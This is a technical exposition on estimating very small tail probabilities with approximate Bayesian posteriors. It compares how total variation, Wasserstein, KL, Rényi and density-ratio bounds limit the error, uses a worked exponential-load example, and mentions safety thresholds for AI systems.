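# Estimating small tail probabilities with approximate Bayesian inference

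## Small probabilities, approximate posteriors and harm thresholds

Bayesian inference is a method of learning about unknown quantities from data. An analyst starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over a model's unknown parameters, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of the data at each value of those parameters. Multiplying the two and rescaling the product so that it integrates to one gives the posterior, which is the probability distribution over the parameters given the data. Most people who compute a posterior want a best estimate and some idea of the spread around it. A tail probability is the chance that a quantity falls beyond a threshold far from its typical values, for instance that a load is heavy enough to break a beam. Tail probabilities are hard to estimate even when the model is right, and an approximation that is accurate near the middle of the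 posterior can get them wrong by orders of magnitude.

### Posteriors and their approximations

Some tail events concern a parameter, such as an unknown rate that may exceed a limit. *An energy-based model approach to rare event probability estimation* (2023) sets the problem up this way: some function of the parameters reaches a threshold, and the parameters follow the posterior. Other tail events concern a future observation, such as the next load. Their chance is a posterior predictive probability, the probability of a future event averaged over the posterior of the model's parameters. With $\theta$ for the parameters and $z$ for the data,

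$$P(\text{event} \mid z) = \int P(\text{event} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid z)\, d\theta .$$

For most realistic models, the posterior has no usable closed form, so analysts approximate it. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) simulates a chain of dependent draws whose long-run distribution is the posterior, and analysts use averages over the draws to estimate averages over the posterior. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues, 2020) calls MCMC the gold standard for sound approximate inference, but notes that its guarantees typically hold only in the limit of infinite running time.

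Variational inference is the faster alternative. It approximates the posterior with the member of a simpler family, often the normal distributions, that minimises a chosen divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another). The usual choice is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$, which is the average of $\log(q/p)$ under $q$, where $q$ is the approximation and $p$ is the posterior. Huggins and colleagues attribute its popularity largely to convenience, because the posterior's unknown normalising constant drops out of the optimisation and every average is taken under $q$, which the analyst has chosen to be easy to work with.

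Prediction from an approximate posterior usually takes two stages, as *Amortized Variational Inference for Joint Posterior and Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes. The analyst draws parameters from the approximate posterior, then runs each draw through the predictive model. Any error in the approximate posterior carries over into the second stage.

Huggins and colleagues list means, variances, standard deviations and mean absolute deviations as the summaries practitioners typically report, and they bound the errors in these. Their list doesn't include tail probabilities, so an error in one could go unnoticed.

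### Absolute and relative error

Small probabilities need estimates with low relative error, which is the error divided by the true value. An estimate that is 0.001 too high is excellent when the true probability is 0.3, because it is off by only a third of one percent. When the true probability is 0.000001, the same error makes the estimate about a thousand times too high, and therefore useless.

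Common measures of accuracy, such as squared error, don't capture relative error in small probabilities. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the example of a true probability of $10^{-100}$ and an estimate of $10^{-10}$. The squared error is only around $10^{-20}$, even though the estimate is too high by a factor of $10^{90}$. They instead score estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, $r - \ln r - 1$, which depends only on the ratio $r$ of the true probability to the estimate.

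Relative error barely changes as a severe underestimate gets worse. An estimate ten times too low has a relative error of $-0.9$, one a million times too low has $-0.999999$, and an estimate of zero has $-1$. For underestimates it is better to state the factor by which the estimate is too low.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that underestimates can miss real failure modes, while overestimates raise false alarms or send auditing effort to the wrong place. The Itakura–Saito loss penalizes underestimates more heavily. By direct calculation, the loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss with an adjustable asymmetry, and in their experiments the ranking of estimation methods changes with the setting. We may therefore be unable to say which method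 is more accurate until we decide which kind of error is worse.

Plain sampling tends to estimate very small probabilities as exactly zero. If an event's probability is well below $1/n$, then $n$ independent draws will almost always contain no instance of it, and as Wu and Hilton observe, the result cannot distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$. Their experiments give a sense of how much sampling it takes to do better. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular token (a word or piece of a word) the top choice of small language models, for tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method was limited to $2^{16}$ model calls, about 65,000, but to find the true values they ran $2^{32}$ random inputs, about 4.3 billion. Even that many inputs should produce a token of probability $10^{-9}$ only about four times.

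### Where small thresholds arise

Finance has worked with small tail probabilities for decades. Value-at-Risk is the loss that a portfolio exceeds with a stated small probability, and Asmussen, Jensen and Rojas-Nandayapa (2014), in *Exponential Family Techniques for the Lognormal Left Tail*, cite the Basel II banking standard as requiring this calculation at probabilities as low as 0.03%. In structural engineering, the event is the failure of a component or a building. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) notes that the probabilities of interest span several orders of magnitude, from those of moderately rare failures to extremely small ones.

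Parulekar and Liu name a probability range of $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-9}$ for deployed language models because these models handle so many queries. An output with a one-in-a-billion chance per query should appear about ten times in ten billion queries.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems as safety-critical as aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices should face standards at least as strict as the exceptionally rigorous ones used to certify those technologies. They doubt that testing alone can show that a system meets such standards. In their simplest example, a self-driving car that completes a million miles without intervention probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. This is weak evidence, because a car that fails exactly once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of completing a million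 miles without failure. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about three million miles. The amount of testing needed grows in inverse proportion to the failure-rate threshold, and the results are of little use if conditions change afterwards, for example if human drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars, as the paper suggests.

What they propose instead is a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI. A guaranteed safe AI system is one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components:

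- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It should cover all future effects that bear on safety and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.
- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. It should encode society's criteria for risk.
- The verifier produces the guarantee that the system satisfies the specification, relative to the world model.

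In the formal version, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the rule the AI system uses to choose actions) and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result is in a permissible set. When the number is a probability of harm, a natural permissible set is all values below a small constant.

The guarantee can be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, meaning a bound that the true probability never exceeds. Where neither is available, Dalrymple and colleagues allow an estimate of an upper bound that converges as computation grows. On their scale of verifiers from 0 to 10, probabilistic inference that converges only in the limit is at level 6, a sound bound is at level 9, and strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. MCMC fits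 the description of level 6. Variational inference with a fixed family arguably falls short of it, because more computation only finds the best member of the family, which may still be far from the posterior in the tail.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest learning world models by Bayesian inference, as a probability distribution over theories given data. Exact inference of this kind is typically intractable, as they acknowledge, so the probability of harm would come from an approximate posterior. Sound bounds exist for some narrower problems. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute upper bounds on the probability that an AI agent violates a security policy when some of the checks are unreliable, such as a detector of personal information that sometimes fails. Their bounds hold whatever the correlations between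 the checks. But the bounds take each check's failure probability as an input, and estimating those inputs from data would raise the problem of small probabilities again.

### A running example with exact answers

The true tail probabilities can be calculated in the following example. Suppose the loads on a structure follow an exponential distribution with unknown rate $\lambda$, so that a load exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-\lambda x}$ and the average load is $1/\lambda$. An engineer has measured ten loads that sum to 10. The prior density is proportional to $1/\lambda$, a conventional choice for someone who does not want to favour any particular scale.

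The likelihood of the ten loads is $\lambda^{10} e^{-10\lambda}$. Multiplying it by the prior gives the posterior density up to a constant, $\lambda^{9} e^{-10\lambda}$. The posterior is therefore a Gamma distribution with shape 10 and rate 10, which has mean 1 and variance 0.1.

For a tail event about the parameter, take a rate above 3, three times the posterior mean. For a Gamma distribution with a whole-number shape, the tail probability is a finite sum:

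$$P(\lambda > 3) = e^{-30} \sum_{k=0}^{9} \frac{30^k}{k!} \approx 7.1 \times 10^{-6}.$$

For a tail event about the future, average $e^{-\lambda x}$ over the posterior. The integral has a closed form:

$$P(X > x) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda x}\, \frac{10^{10}}{9!}\, \lambda^{9} e^{-10\lambda}\, d\lambda = \left(\frac{10}{10+x}\right)^{10}.$$

At $x = 20$ this is $(1/3)^{10}$, or $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$. At $x = 100$ it is $(1/11)^{10}$, or $3.9 \times 10^{-11}$.

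Now suppose that the engineer does not know these answers and uses variational inference. The rate has to be positive, so a standard move is to fit a normal distribution to its logarithm, $y = \log\lambda$. The posterior density of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(10y - 10e^{y})$. For a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the reverse KL divergence is, apart from a constant,

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log s^2 - 10m + 10\,e^{m + s^2/2}.$$

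Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives $m = -s^2/2$, and setting the derivative with respect to $s^2$ to zero then gives $s^2 = 0.1$. The fit therefore has mean $-0.05$ and variance 0.1, while the true posterior of the log rate has mean $-0.051$ and variance 0.105.

This is a very good fit by the usual standards, with a minimised divergence of about 0.008. Huggins and colleagues remark that variational fits can easily have divergences between 1 and almost 500.

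The fitted probability that the rate exceeds 3 is a normal tail, 3.63 standard deviations out, and comes to $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$. The load probabilities take more work. They require the average of $e^{-\lambda x}$ when $\lambda$ is lognormal (its logarithm is normal), and this average has no known closed form, as Miles (2018), in *The Laplace transform of the lognormal distribution*, explains. Asmussen and colleagues give a formula that is accurate enough here. For a lognormal variable whose logarithm has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $e^{-t\lambda}$ is close to

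$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+W}} \exp\left(-\frac{W^2 + 2W}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \text{where } W e^{W} = t\sigma^2 .$$

*Scalable expectation propagation for generalized linear models* (2024) points out that a non-zero mean $m$ only changes $t$ to $t e^{m}$. For $x = 100$, this gives $t = 100\,e^{-0.05} \approx 95.1$, $W \approx 1.714$ and a result of $9.2 \times 10^{-15}$. The formula leaves out a factor that is within 0.1% of one.

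| Quantity | Exact | Variational fit | Fit divided by exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the rate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the rate | 0.316 | 0.324 | 1.03 |
| P(next load above 1) | 0.3855 | 0.3858 | 1.001 |
| P(next load above 20) | $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.35 |
| P(next load above 100) | $3.9 \times 10^{-11}$ | $9.2 \times 10^{-15}$ | 0.00024 |
| P(rate above 3) | $7.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 20 |

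An analyst would normally check the first three rows, which look fine. Further out, the fit underestimates the probability of a load above 100 by a factor of about 4,200 and overestimates the probability of a rate above 3 by a factor of about 20. No single safety factor corrects both errors, because they run in opposite directions. Large loads are most likely when the rate is small, so the first error comes from the shape of the fitted distribution's lower tail and the second from the shape of its upper tail.

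A rule that allows an action only when the estimated probability of harm is below a fixed limit would be subject to both errors. If harm meant a load above 100 and the limit were $10^{-12}$, the rule would allow the action based on the fit's estimate, even though the true probability would be 39 times the limit. If harm meant a rate above 3 and the limit were $10^{-4}$, the rule would block an acceptable action because the fit overestimates the probability.

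## Checking whether a known error bound settles the question

Some approximation methods come with a bound on the distance between the approximation and the posterior. This bound is sometimes enough to show that the probability of a rare event is below a given limit, say one in a million. Let $P$ be the posterior, $Q$ the approximation and $A$ the event. The analyst knows $Q(A)$ and uses the bound to find the largest possible value of $P(A)$. If that value is below the limit, no further computation is needed.

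A known error bound rarely settles the question, because most of the usual distances between the posterior and its approximation limit only the absolute error in a probability. The exceptions depend on high powers of the density ratio $dP/dQ$, the posterior's density at a point divided by the approximation's.

### Total variation

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event:

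$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)| .$$

A bound of 0.01 puts $P(A)$ within 0.01 of $Q(A)$. If $Q(A)$ is $10^{-9}$, then $P(A)$ can be anything from 0 to about 0.01.

No cleverer argument can narrow this range. Let $Q_A$ be $Q$ conditioned on the event, and let $P = (1-\varepsilon)Q + \varepsilon Q_A$. A draw from this $P$ is an ordinary draw from $Q$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and otherwise it lands in $A$ for certain. Then

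$$P(A) - Q(A) = \varepsilon\,(1 - Q(A)) = \mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

so the error in this one event uses up the whole distance. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $Q(A) = 10^{-9}$, the approximation is too low by a factor of ten million. To guarantee a probability below $10^{-6}$, the analyst needs a total variation bound below $10^{-6}$.

A bound on KL divergence gives a bound on total variation. Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Bounds on the Error of Bayesian Posterior Approximations*, show that when the divergence is below 1, the probability of any interval is off by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. This is useful for credible intervals, as they point out, because an interval that contains 95% of the approximation's probability contains nearly 95% of the posterior's if the divergence is small. The bound is much too weak for rare events. The variational fit in the running example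 has a reverse KL divergence of 0.0083, so the bound allows an error of up to 0.065. Guaranteeing an error of at most $10^{-6}$ would require a divergence below $2 \times 10^{-12}$.

Several other distances have the same defect. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, study a large class of divergences, each of which averages some convex function of the density ratio. They derive the highest probability of exceeding $x$ under any distribution within a given divergence of a reference model. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the triangular discrimination, this worst-case probability approaches a positive constant as $x$ grows. If the triangular discrimination is at most $\delta$, the constant is $2\delta/(2+\delta)$, or about 0.01 for $\delta = 0.01$, however improbable the event is under the reference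 model.

### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. The 2-Wasserstein distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance the mass can move in doing so. It suits the summaries that analysts usually report. Huggins and colleagues prove that a 2-Wasserstein distance of at most $\varepsilon$ puts the mean and every standard deviation within $\varepsilon$ of the truth.

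The bound does not control tail probabilities in the same way, because moving a tiny amount of mass a long way can leave the distance between the distributions small. Moving mass $d^2/r^2$ over a distance $r$ gives a distribution within $\sqrt{(d^2/r^2)\, r^2} = d$ of the original. Suppose the approximation is a standard normal, the event is exceeding $r = 5$, and the distance bound is $d = 0.01$. Under the normal, this event has probability $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$. Moving mass of $4 \times 10^{-6}$ from the centre out to 5 stays within the bound and raises the probability to $4.3 \times 10^{-6}$, about 15 times the original.

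A worse case is possible, because moving mass that starts closer to 5 adds less to the distance. Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, use a known duality result to find the worst case. Its probability equals the nominal probability (the one under $Q$) of an enlarged event, which contains every point within some distance $u$ of the original event. They choose $u$ so that moving all the added mass into the original event uses exactly the permitted distance. For the normal example, the enlarged event begins at about 3.74, and the worst-case probability is $9.2 \times 10^{-5}$, about 320 times the nominal value. The mean and standard deviation would still be right to within 0.01. To bring the worst case down to $10^{-6}$, the analyst would need a distance bound of about 0.00014.

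The gap widens as the event gets rarer. Ahn and colleagues consider a standard normal in any number of dimensions and a convex event whose nearest point is at distance $r$ from the centre. They prove that for any fixed radius $\delta$, the worst-case probability $p_r$ satisfies

$$\liminf_{r \to \infty} r^2 p_r \ge \delta^2 ,$$

so it falls no faster than $1/r^2$, while the nominal probability decays exponentially. The reason is the same accounting as above. The worst-case plan spends its whole budget of $\delta^2$ on mass that travels no further than $r$, so it must move at least $\delta^2/r^2$ of it.

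Their numerical example uses a wedge-shaped event in two dimensions and a radius of only 0.001. At $r = 2$ the worst-case probability is $2.4 \times 10^{-3}$, less than twice the nominal probability of about $1.35 \times 10^{-3}$ (calculated directly). At $r = 5$ the worst case is $3.1 \times 10^{-6}$, about 360 times the nominal probability of $8.5 \times 10^{-9}$.

Heavy-tailed models behave similarly. Birghila and colleagues study a version of the distance in which two points are $|y^s - z^s|$ apart, and find that the worst-case probability of exceeding $x$ approaches $\delta x^{-s}$. If the reference model's tail is lighter than $x^{-s}$, the exponent depends only on the analyst's choice of $s$.

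In their application this does little harm. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the largest 5% of 2,167 Danish fire insurance claims, and the worst-case tail is only slightly above the fit's 95% confidence band. But the fitted tail already falls only as about $x^{-2}$, so with $s = 1.5$ the worst-case tail can't be much heavier. They also estimated the radius from the distance between the fit and the data. This estimate is not a proven bound, and it carries little information about claims larger than any in the data.

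Wasserstein bounds work somewhat better for future events, because these involve averaging a smooth function of the parameters. Huggins and colleagues show that if a function's slope never exceeds $L$ in size, the error in its average is at most $L\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the 1-Wasserstein distance (the average distance moved under the plan that minimizes it). In the running example, the chance of a load above $x$ is the average of $e^{-\lambda x}$, whose slope is at most $x$ in size, so the error for a load above 100 is at most $100\varepsilon$. The bound is still on absolute error, and guaranteeing a probability below $10^{-10}$ would require an $\varepsilon$ of less than $10^{-12}$.

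### KL divergence

Variational inference minimises the reverse KL divergence, so an analyst is more likely to know something about this distance than about any other. A small reverse KL divergence does not even guarantee that the approximation's mean or variance is accurate. Huggins and colleagues construct two simple counterexamples.

In the first, the posterior is a Weibull distribution with shape $k$ and the approximation is a Weibull with shape $k/2$. The reverse KL divergence is below 0.9, but the error in the mean grows without limit as $k$ approaches zero, even in units of the posterior's standard deviation. Direct calculation at $k = 0.2$ gives a posterior mean of 120 and an approximate mean of about 3.6 million, an error of about 1,900 posterior standard deviations.

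In the second example, a standard normal approximates a Student t-distribution. As the degrees of freedom fall to 2, the true variance goes to infinity, but the divergence stays below 0.12. The approximation also gets tail probabilities badly wrong. At 2 degrees of freedom, a t-distributed variable exceeds 5 with probability 0.019, while the normal approximation gives $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, which is too low by a factor of about 66,000.

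These constructions need a large enough divergence, and 0.9 is not tiny. Their 2018 paper gives an example with two normal distributions in which the squared error in the mean is $e^{2\delta} - 1$ times the approximation's variance, where $\delta$ is the divergence. At $\delta = 5$, the approximation's mean is off by about 148 of its standard deviations.

For a rare event, the exact limit that a KL bound puts on $P(A)$ follows from a general property: grouping outcomes together never increases the divergence. Group them into $A$ and everything else. If $Q(A)$ is negligible, the reverse divergence between the two groupings is $-\log(1 - P(A))$, and so

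$$P(A) \le 1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)} \approx \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P).$$

A reverse KL divergence of 0.0083 therefore allows an event that the approximation treats as practically impossible to have a true probability of up to 0.0083. The bound is tight, since a mixture of $Q$ and a small amount of mass where $Q$ has none attains it.

The forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, is only a little more useful. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On Distributionally Robust Extreme Value Analysis*, study the highest tail probability among all distributions within a given forward divergence $\delta$ of a reference model. The worst case multiplies the reference density by one constant on the event and by another constant off it. Its probability $p$ solves

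$$p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} = \delta, \qquad q = Q(A).$$

For small $q$ the solution is roughly $\delta / \log(1/q)$, so it shrinks very slowly as the nominal probability $q$ falls. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a nominal probability of $10^{-6}$, the true probability could be as high as 0.0016. Making the nominal probability a million times smaller lowers this worst case only to 0.0005.

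Blanchet and Murthy prove that if the reference is a Gumbel distribution, whose tail is exponential, then for any positive radius the worst-case probability of exceeding $x$ falls only about as fast as $1/x$. A different distribution attains the worst case at each $x$, but a single member of the set can have a tail of order $1/x^2$, which makes its variance infinite. If the reference tail follows a power law, the worst-case probability decays only logarithmically. They conclude that worst-case analyses of this kind are often too pessimistic to be useful.

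### Rényi divergence

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$ gives more weight to places where the posterior has much more density than the approximation:

$$D_\alpha(P\|Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \int \left(\frac{dP}{dQ}\right)^{\alpha} dQ .$$

As $\alpha$ falls to 1 it becomes the forward KL divergence. A bound on event probabilities follows in two steps. First write $P(A)$ as an average of the density ratio over the event, then apply Hölder's inequality with exponents $\alpha$ and $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$:

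$$P(A) = \int_A \frac{dP}{dQ}\, dQ \;\le\; \left(\int \left(\frac{dP}{dQ}\right)^{\alpha} dQ\right)^{1/\alpha} Q(A)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

By the definition of the divergence, the first factor on the right is $\exp\left(\tfrac{\alpha-1}{\alpha} D_\alpha(P\|Q)\right)$. Therefore

$$P(A) \le \left(Q(A)\, e^{D_\alpha(P\|Q)}\right)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

*Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence* (Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis, 2013) derives the same inequality from a more general formula. Its divergence is the one above divided by $\alpha$, so divergence values taken from the paper need to be multiplied by $\alpha$ to match. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives a lower bound, $P(A) \ge Q(A)^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)} e^{-D_\alpha(Q\|P)}$, which can show that a probability exceeds a limit.

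Unlike the earlier bounds, this one goes to zero as a power of $Q(A)$, but at low orders the exponent is small, so $Q(A)$ must be far smaller than the target bound. At $\alpha = 2$ the bound is $\sqrt{Q(A)\,e^{D_2}}$, so a bound of $10^{-6}$ requires $Q(A)$ to be near $10^{-12}$ even when the divergence is close to zero. At $\alpha = 10$ the exponent is 0.9, and a $Q(A)$ of about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ is enough if $D_{10}$ is small.

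Part of the loss at order 2 comes from Hölder's inequality. Blanchet and Murthy have an equation for the exact worst case at every order, and at $\alpha = 2$ it simplifies to

$$p = q + \sqrt{(e^{D_2} - 1)\, q\,(1-q)} .$$

With $D_2 = 0.01$, this gives a bound of $10^{-6}$ once $Q(A)$ is below about $10^{-10}$. Because the bound scales with the square root of $Q(A)$, the possible relative error still grows as the event gets rarer.

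The order also determines how heavy the worst-case tail can be. Blanchet and Murthy show that for any order above 1, light-tailed references of the Gumbel type have light-tailed worst cases. A power-law tail $x^{-\beta}$ becomes roughly $x^{-\beta(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$. The new exponent doesn't depend on the size of the divergence, and its factor $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$ is the same fraction as in Hölder's bound.

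A Rényi bound helps with tail probabilities even though it doesn't control means or variances. In a Weibull example from Huggins and colleagues, the order-2 Rényi divergence from posterior to approximation is below 0.4, yet the mean and variance can be arbitrarily wrong. This is possible because KL and Rényi divergences, like event probabilities, stay the same when the analyst changes variables, for instance from $\lambda$ to $\log\lambda$, while means and variances do not. Changing the Weibull shape $k$ in the example amounts to such a change of variables, so the divergence stays fixed while the error in the mean grows without limit. Wasserstein distance depends on the variable's scale, so it controls means and standard deviations. An analyst who needs guarantees for these as well as for tail probabilities therefore needs a Wasserstein bound in addition to a Rényi bound.

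The analyst can use whichever order gives the best bound. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, optimise over the order and show when the resulting bound is informative. If the Rényi divergence is finite for some order above 1, the upper bound is below 1 whenever the forward KL divergence is less than $-\log Q(A)$. This threshold is 13.8 for $Q(A) = 10^{-6}$, so the bound is usually informative. However, even a bound well below 1 can be far above the limit.

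Atar and colleagues give the Rényi divergence between normal distributions in closed form, which makes it easy to check how much the choice of order matters. Suppose the posterior is standard normal and the approximation has the same mean but a variance of 0.9. The true probability of exceeding 5 is $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, and the approximation gives $6.8 \times 10^{-8}$. The order-2 bound is $2.6 \times 10^{-4}$, only slightly better than the bound of $3.8 \times 10^{-4}$ from the forward KL divergence. At $\alpha = 9.7$, close to the best order, the bound is $4.2 \times 10^{-7}$, within a factor of 1.5 of the true probability. At $\alpha = 10$ and above, the divergence is infinite, so the bound gives no information.

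An approximation that is much too narrow has no useful order-2 bound either, because $D_2(P\|Q)$ is infinite when the approximation's variance is at most half the posterior's.

### When the divergence is infinite

In the running example the Rényi divergence from posterior to fit is infinite at every order above 1. The fit is normal in $y = \log\lambda$, so apart from constants the integrand for order $\alpha$ is

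$$\exp\left(10\alpha y - 10\alpha e^{y} + 5(\alpha-1)(y+0.05)^2\right).$$

As $y$ goes to minus infinity, the squared term outgrows the linear one and the integral diverges. As the rate $\lambda$ approaches zero, the posterior density falls like $\lambda^9$, while the fitted density falls faster than any power of $\lambda$. The reverse and forward KL divergences are still small, at 0.0083 and 0.0092, because they average only the logarithm of the density ratio.

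An analyst without the exact posterior could easily miss the problem. Huggins and colleagues bound the Rényi divergence using two quantities from variational inference. The evidence lower bound (ELBO) is a lower bound on the logarithm of the posterior's normalising constant, and the $\chi$ upper bound (CUBO) is an upper bound on the same number. The difference between them limits the divergence:

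$$D_\alpha(P\|Q) \le \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\left(\mathrm{CUBO}_\alpha - \mathrm{ELBO}\right).$$

Software estimates the CUBO by averaging a power of the density ratio over draws from the approximation. In the running example at order 2, the integrand doesn't begin to rise again until $y$ is 5.1 standard deviations below the fit's mean. Only about one draw in seven million from the fit is that low, so an estimate from a few thousand draws would almost certainly be small and finite, even though the true value is infinite.

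A common diagnostic, $\hat{k}$, has a similar weakness. It estimates the reciprocal of the highest order at which the Rényi divergence is finite, and a usual rule accepts approximations with values up to 0.7. The true value in the running example is 1, so the rule would reject the approximation if it used that value. But $\hat{k}$ is estimated from draws, and Huggins and colleagues found poor approximations for which it was small.

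### Bounding the density ratio

The simplest useful guarantee comes from a bound on the density ratio itself. If $dP/dQ \le C$ everywhere, then integrating over the event gives

$$P(A) \le C\, Q(A).$$

Dupuis and colleagues obtain this as the limit of their bound at infinite order and call it crude, because other orders can give a tighter bound for a particular event. For a small limit, its advantage is that the relative error doesn't grow as the event gets rarer.

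An approximation that is slightly too wide can give a useful bound. Suppose again that the posterior is standard normal, but now the approximation has a variance of 1.1. The ratio of the posterior density to the approximate density is never above $\sqrt{1.1} \approx 1.05$. The approximation gives a probability of $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ for values above 5, so the analyst can guarantee that the true probability is below $9.8 \times 10^{-7}$, which meets a limit of one in a million. With a variance of 0.9, the ratio has no upper bound. Whether an approximation is too wide or too narrow depends partly on the divergence used to fit it.

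The ratio only has to be bounded on the event. For a rate above 3 in the running example, the density ratio is 0.088 at the threshold and falls as the rate increases, because the fit's upper tail is too heavy. Multiplying 0.088 by the fit's estimate of $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$ gives an upper bound of $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$. This bound depends on the posterior's normalising constant, which an analyst usually doesn't know. The ELBO never exceeds the constant's logarithm, so using the ELBO in place of that logarithm cannot lower the bound. Here it raises the bound by less than 1%, to $1.25 \times 10^{-5}$, which is less than twice the true value.

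The table compares the upper bounds for the running example, assuming that the analyst knows each divergence exactly. The posterior and the fit use the same exponential distribution for a load given its rate, so the KL and Rényi divergences are the same for the rate and load together as for the rate alone. The KL and Rényi bounds therefore apply to loads as well as rates.

| Basis of the bound | P(rate above 3) | P(next load above 100) |
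|---|---|---|
| Total variation, from $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Reverse KL of 0.0083 | 0.0090 | 0.0083 |
| Forward KL of 0.0092 | 0.0039 | 0.00039 |
| Rényi divergence, any order above 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Density ratio on the event | $1.25 \times 10^{-5}$ | none |
| True probability | $7.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{-11}$ |

The density ratio gives a bound for the event defined by the rate because that event excludes the region near zero, where the fitted density is too low. A load above 100 can occur at any rate, so that event includes the region near zero, where the ratio has no upper bound. Even when the ratio is bounded, the analyst has to find its maximum over the whole event, which is difficult in models with many parameters. A numerical search that stops at a lower peak will give a bound that is too small.

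## Averaging over uncertain parameters instead of plugging in an estimate

When no error bound is tight enough, the analyst has to estimate the tail probability. For a future event, it is quickest to plug in a single estimate of the parameters and treat it as known. The usual choices are the posterior mean and the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the value that makes the data most probable. *Addressing the Impact of Data Truncation and Parameter Uncertainty on Operational Risk* (2009) reports that banks typically plugged in an estimate when calculating how much capital to hold. The correct Bayesian calculation averages the event's probability over the full posterior. For rare events the two results can differ by many orders of magnitude, and averaging over a posterior that is too narrow usually gives a result between them.

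### The same probability calculated three ways

In the running example, the posterior for the rate is Gamma(10, 10), and both the posterior mean and the maximum-likelihood estimate are 1. If we plug in a rate of 1, the probability that the next load exceeds 20 is $e^{-20}$, or $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$. Averaging over the posterior gives the exact answer, $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$, which is about 8,200 times higher.

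A Gamma(40, 40) distribution is an example of a posterior that is too narrow, with the same mean and a quarter of the variance. The engineer would get it by mistakenly counting each of the ten loads four times. Under this posterior, a load exceeds $x$ with probability $(40/(40+x))^{40}$.

| Event | Rate of 1 plugged in | Posterior too narrow | Full posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next load above 1 | 0.368 | 0.372 | 0.386 |
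| Next load above 20 | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | $9.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Next load above 100 | $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{-22}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{-11}$ |

The exact answer is so much higher because very large loads come mostly from low rates. If the next load exceeds 20, the updated distribution of the rate is Gamma(10, 30), with a mean of 1/3. The original posterior gives only a 0.24% chance of a rate below 1/3. But a load above 20 is about 600,000 times more likely at a rate of 1/3 than at a rate of 1, so these improbable rates contribute much of the total probability of such a load. The plug-in calculation leaves them out, and the narrow posterior gives them almost no weight.

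A normal model shows how sensitive the answer is to the posterior's width. Let $X$ be normal with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and let the posterior for that mean be normal with mean 0 and variance $v$. The predictive distribution of $X$ is then normal with variance $1+v$, so

$$P(X > a) = \Phi\left(-\frac{a}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose that the correct value of $v$ is 1.

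| Posterior variance used | $P(X>1)$ | $P(X>6)$ | Factor too low at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.240 | $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1 |
| 0.81 | 0.229 | $4.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.207 | $4.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 23 |
| 0.25 | 0.186 | $4.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | 275 |
| 0 (plug-in) | 0.159 | $9.9 \times 10^{-10}$ | 11,000 |

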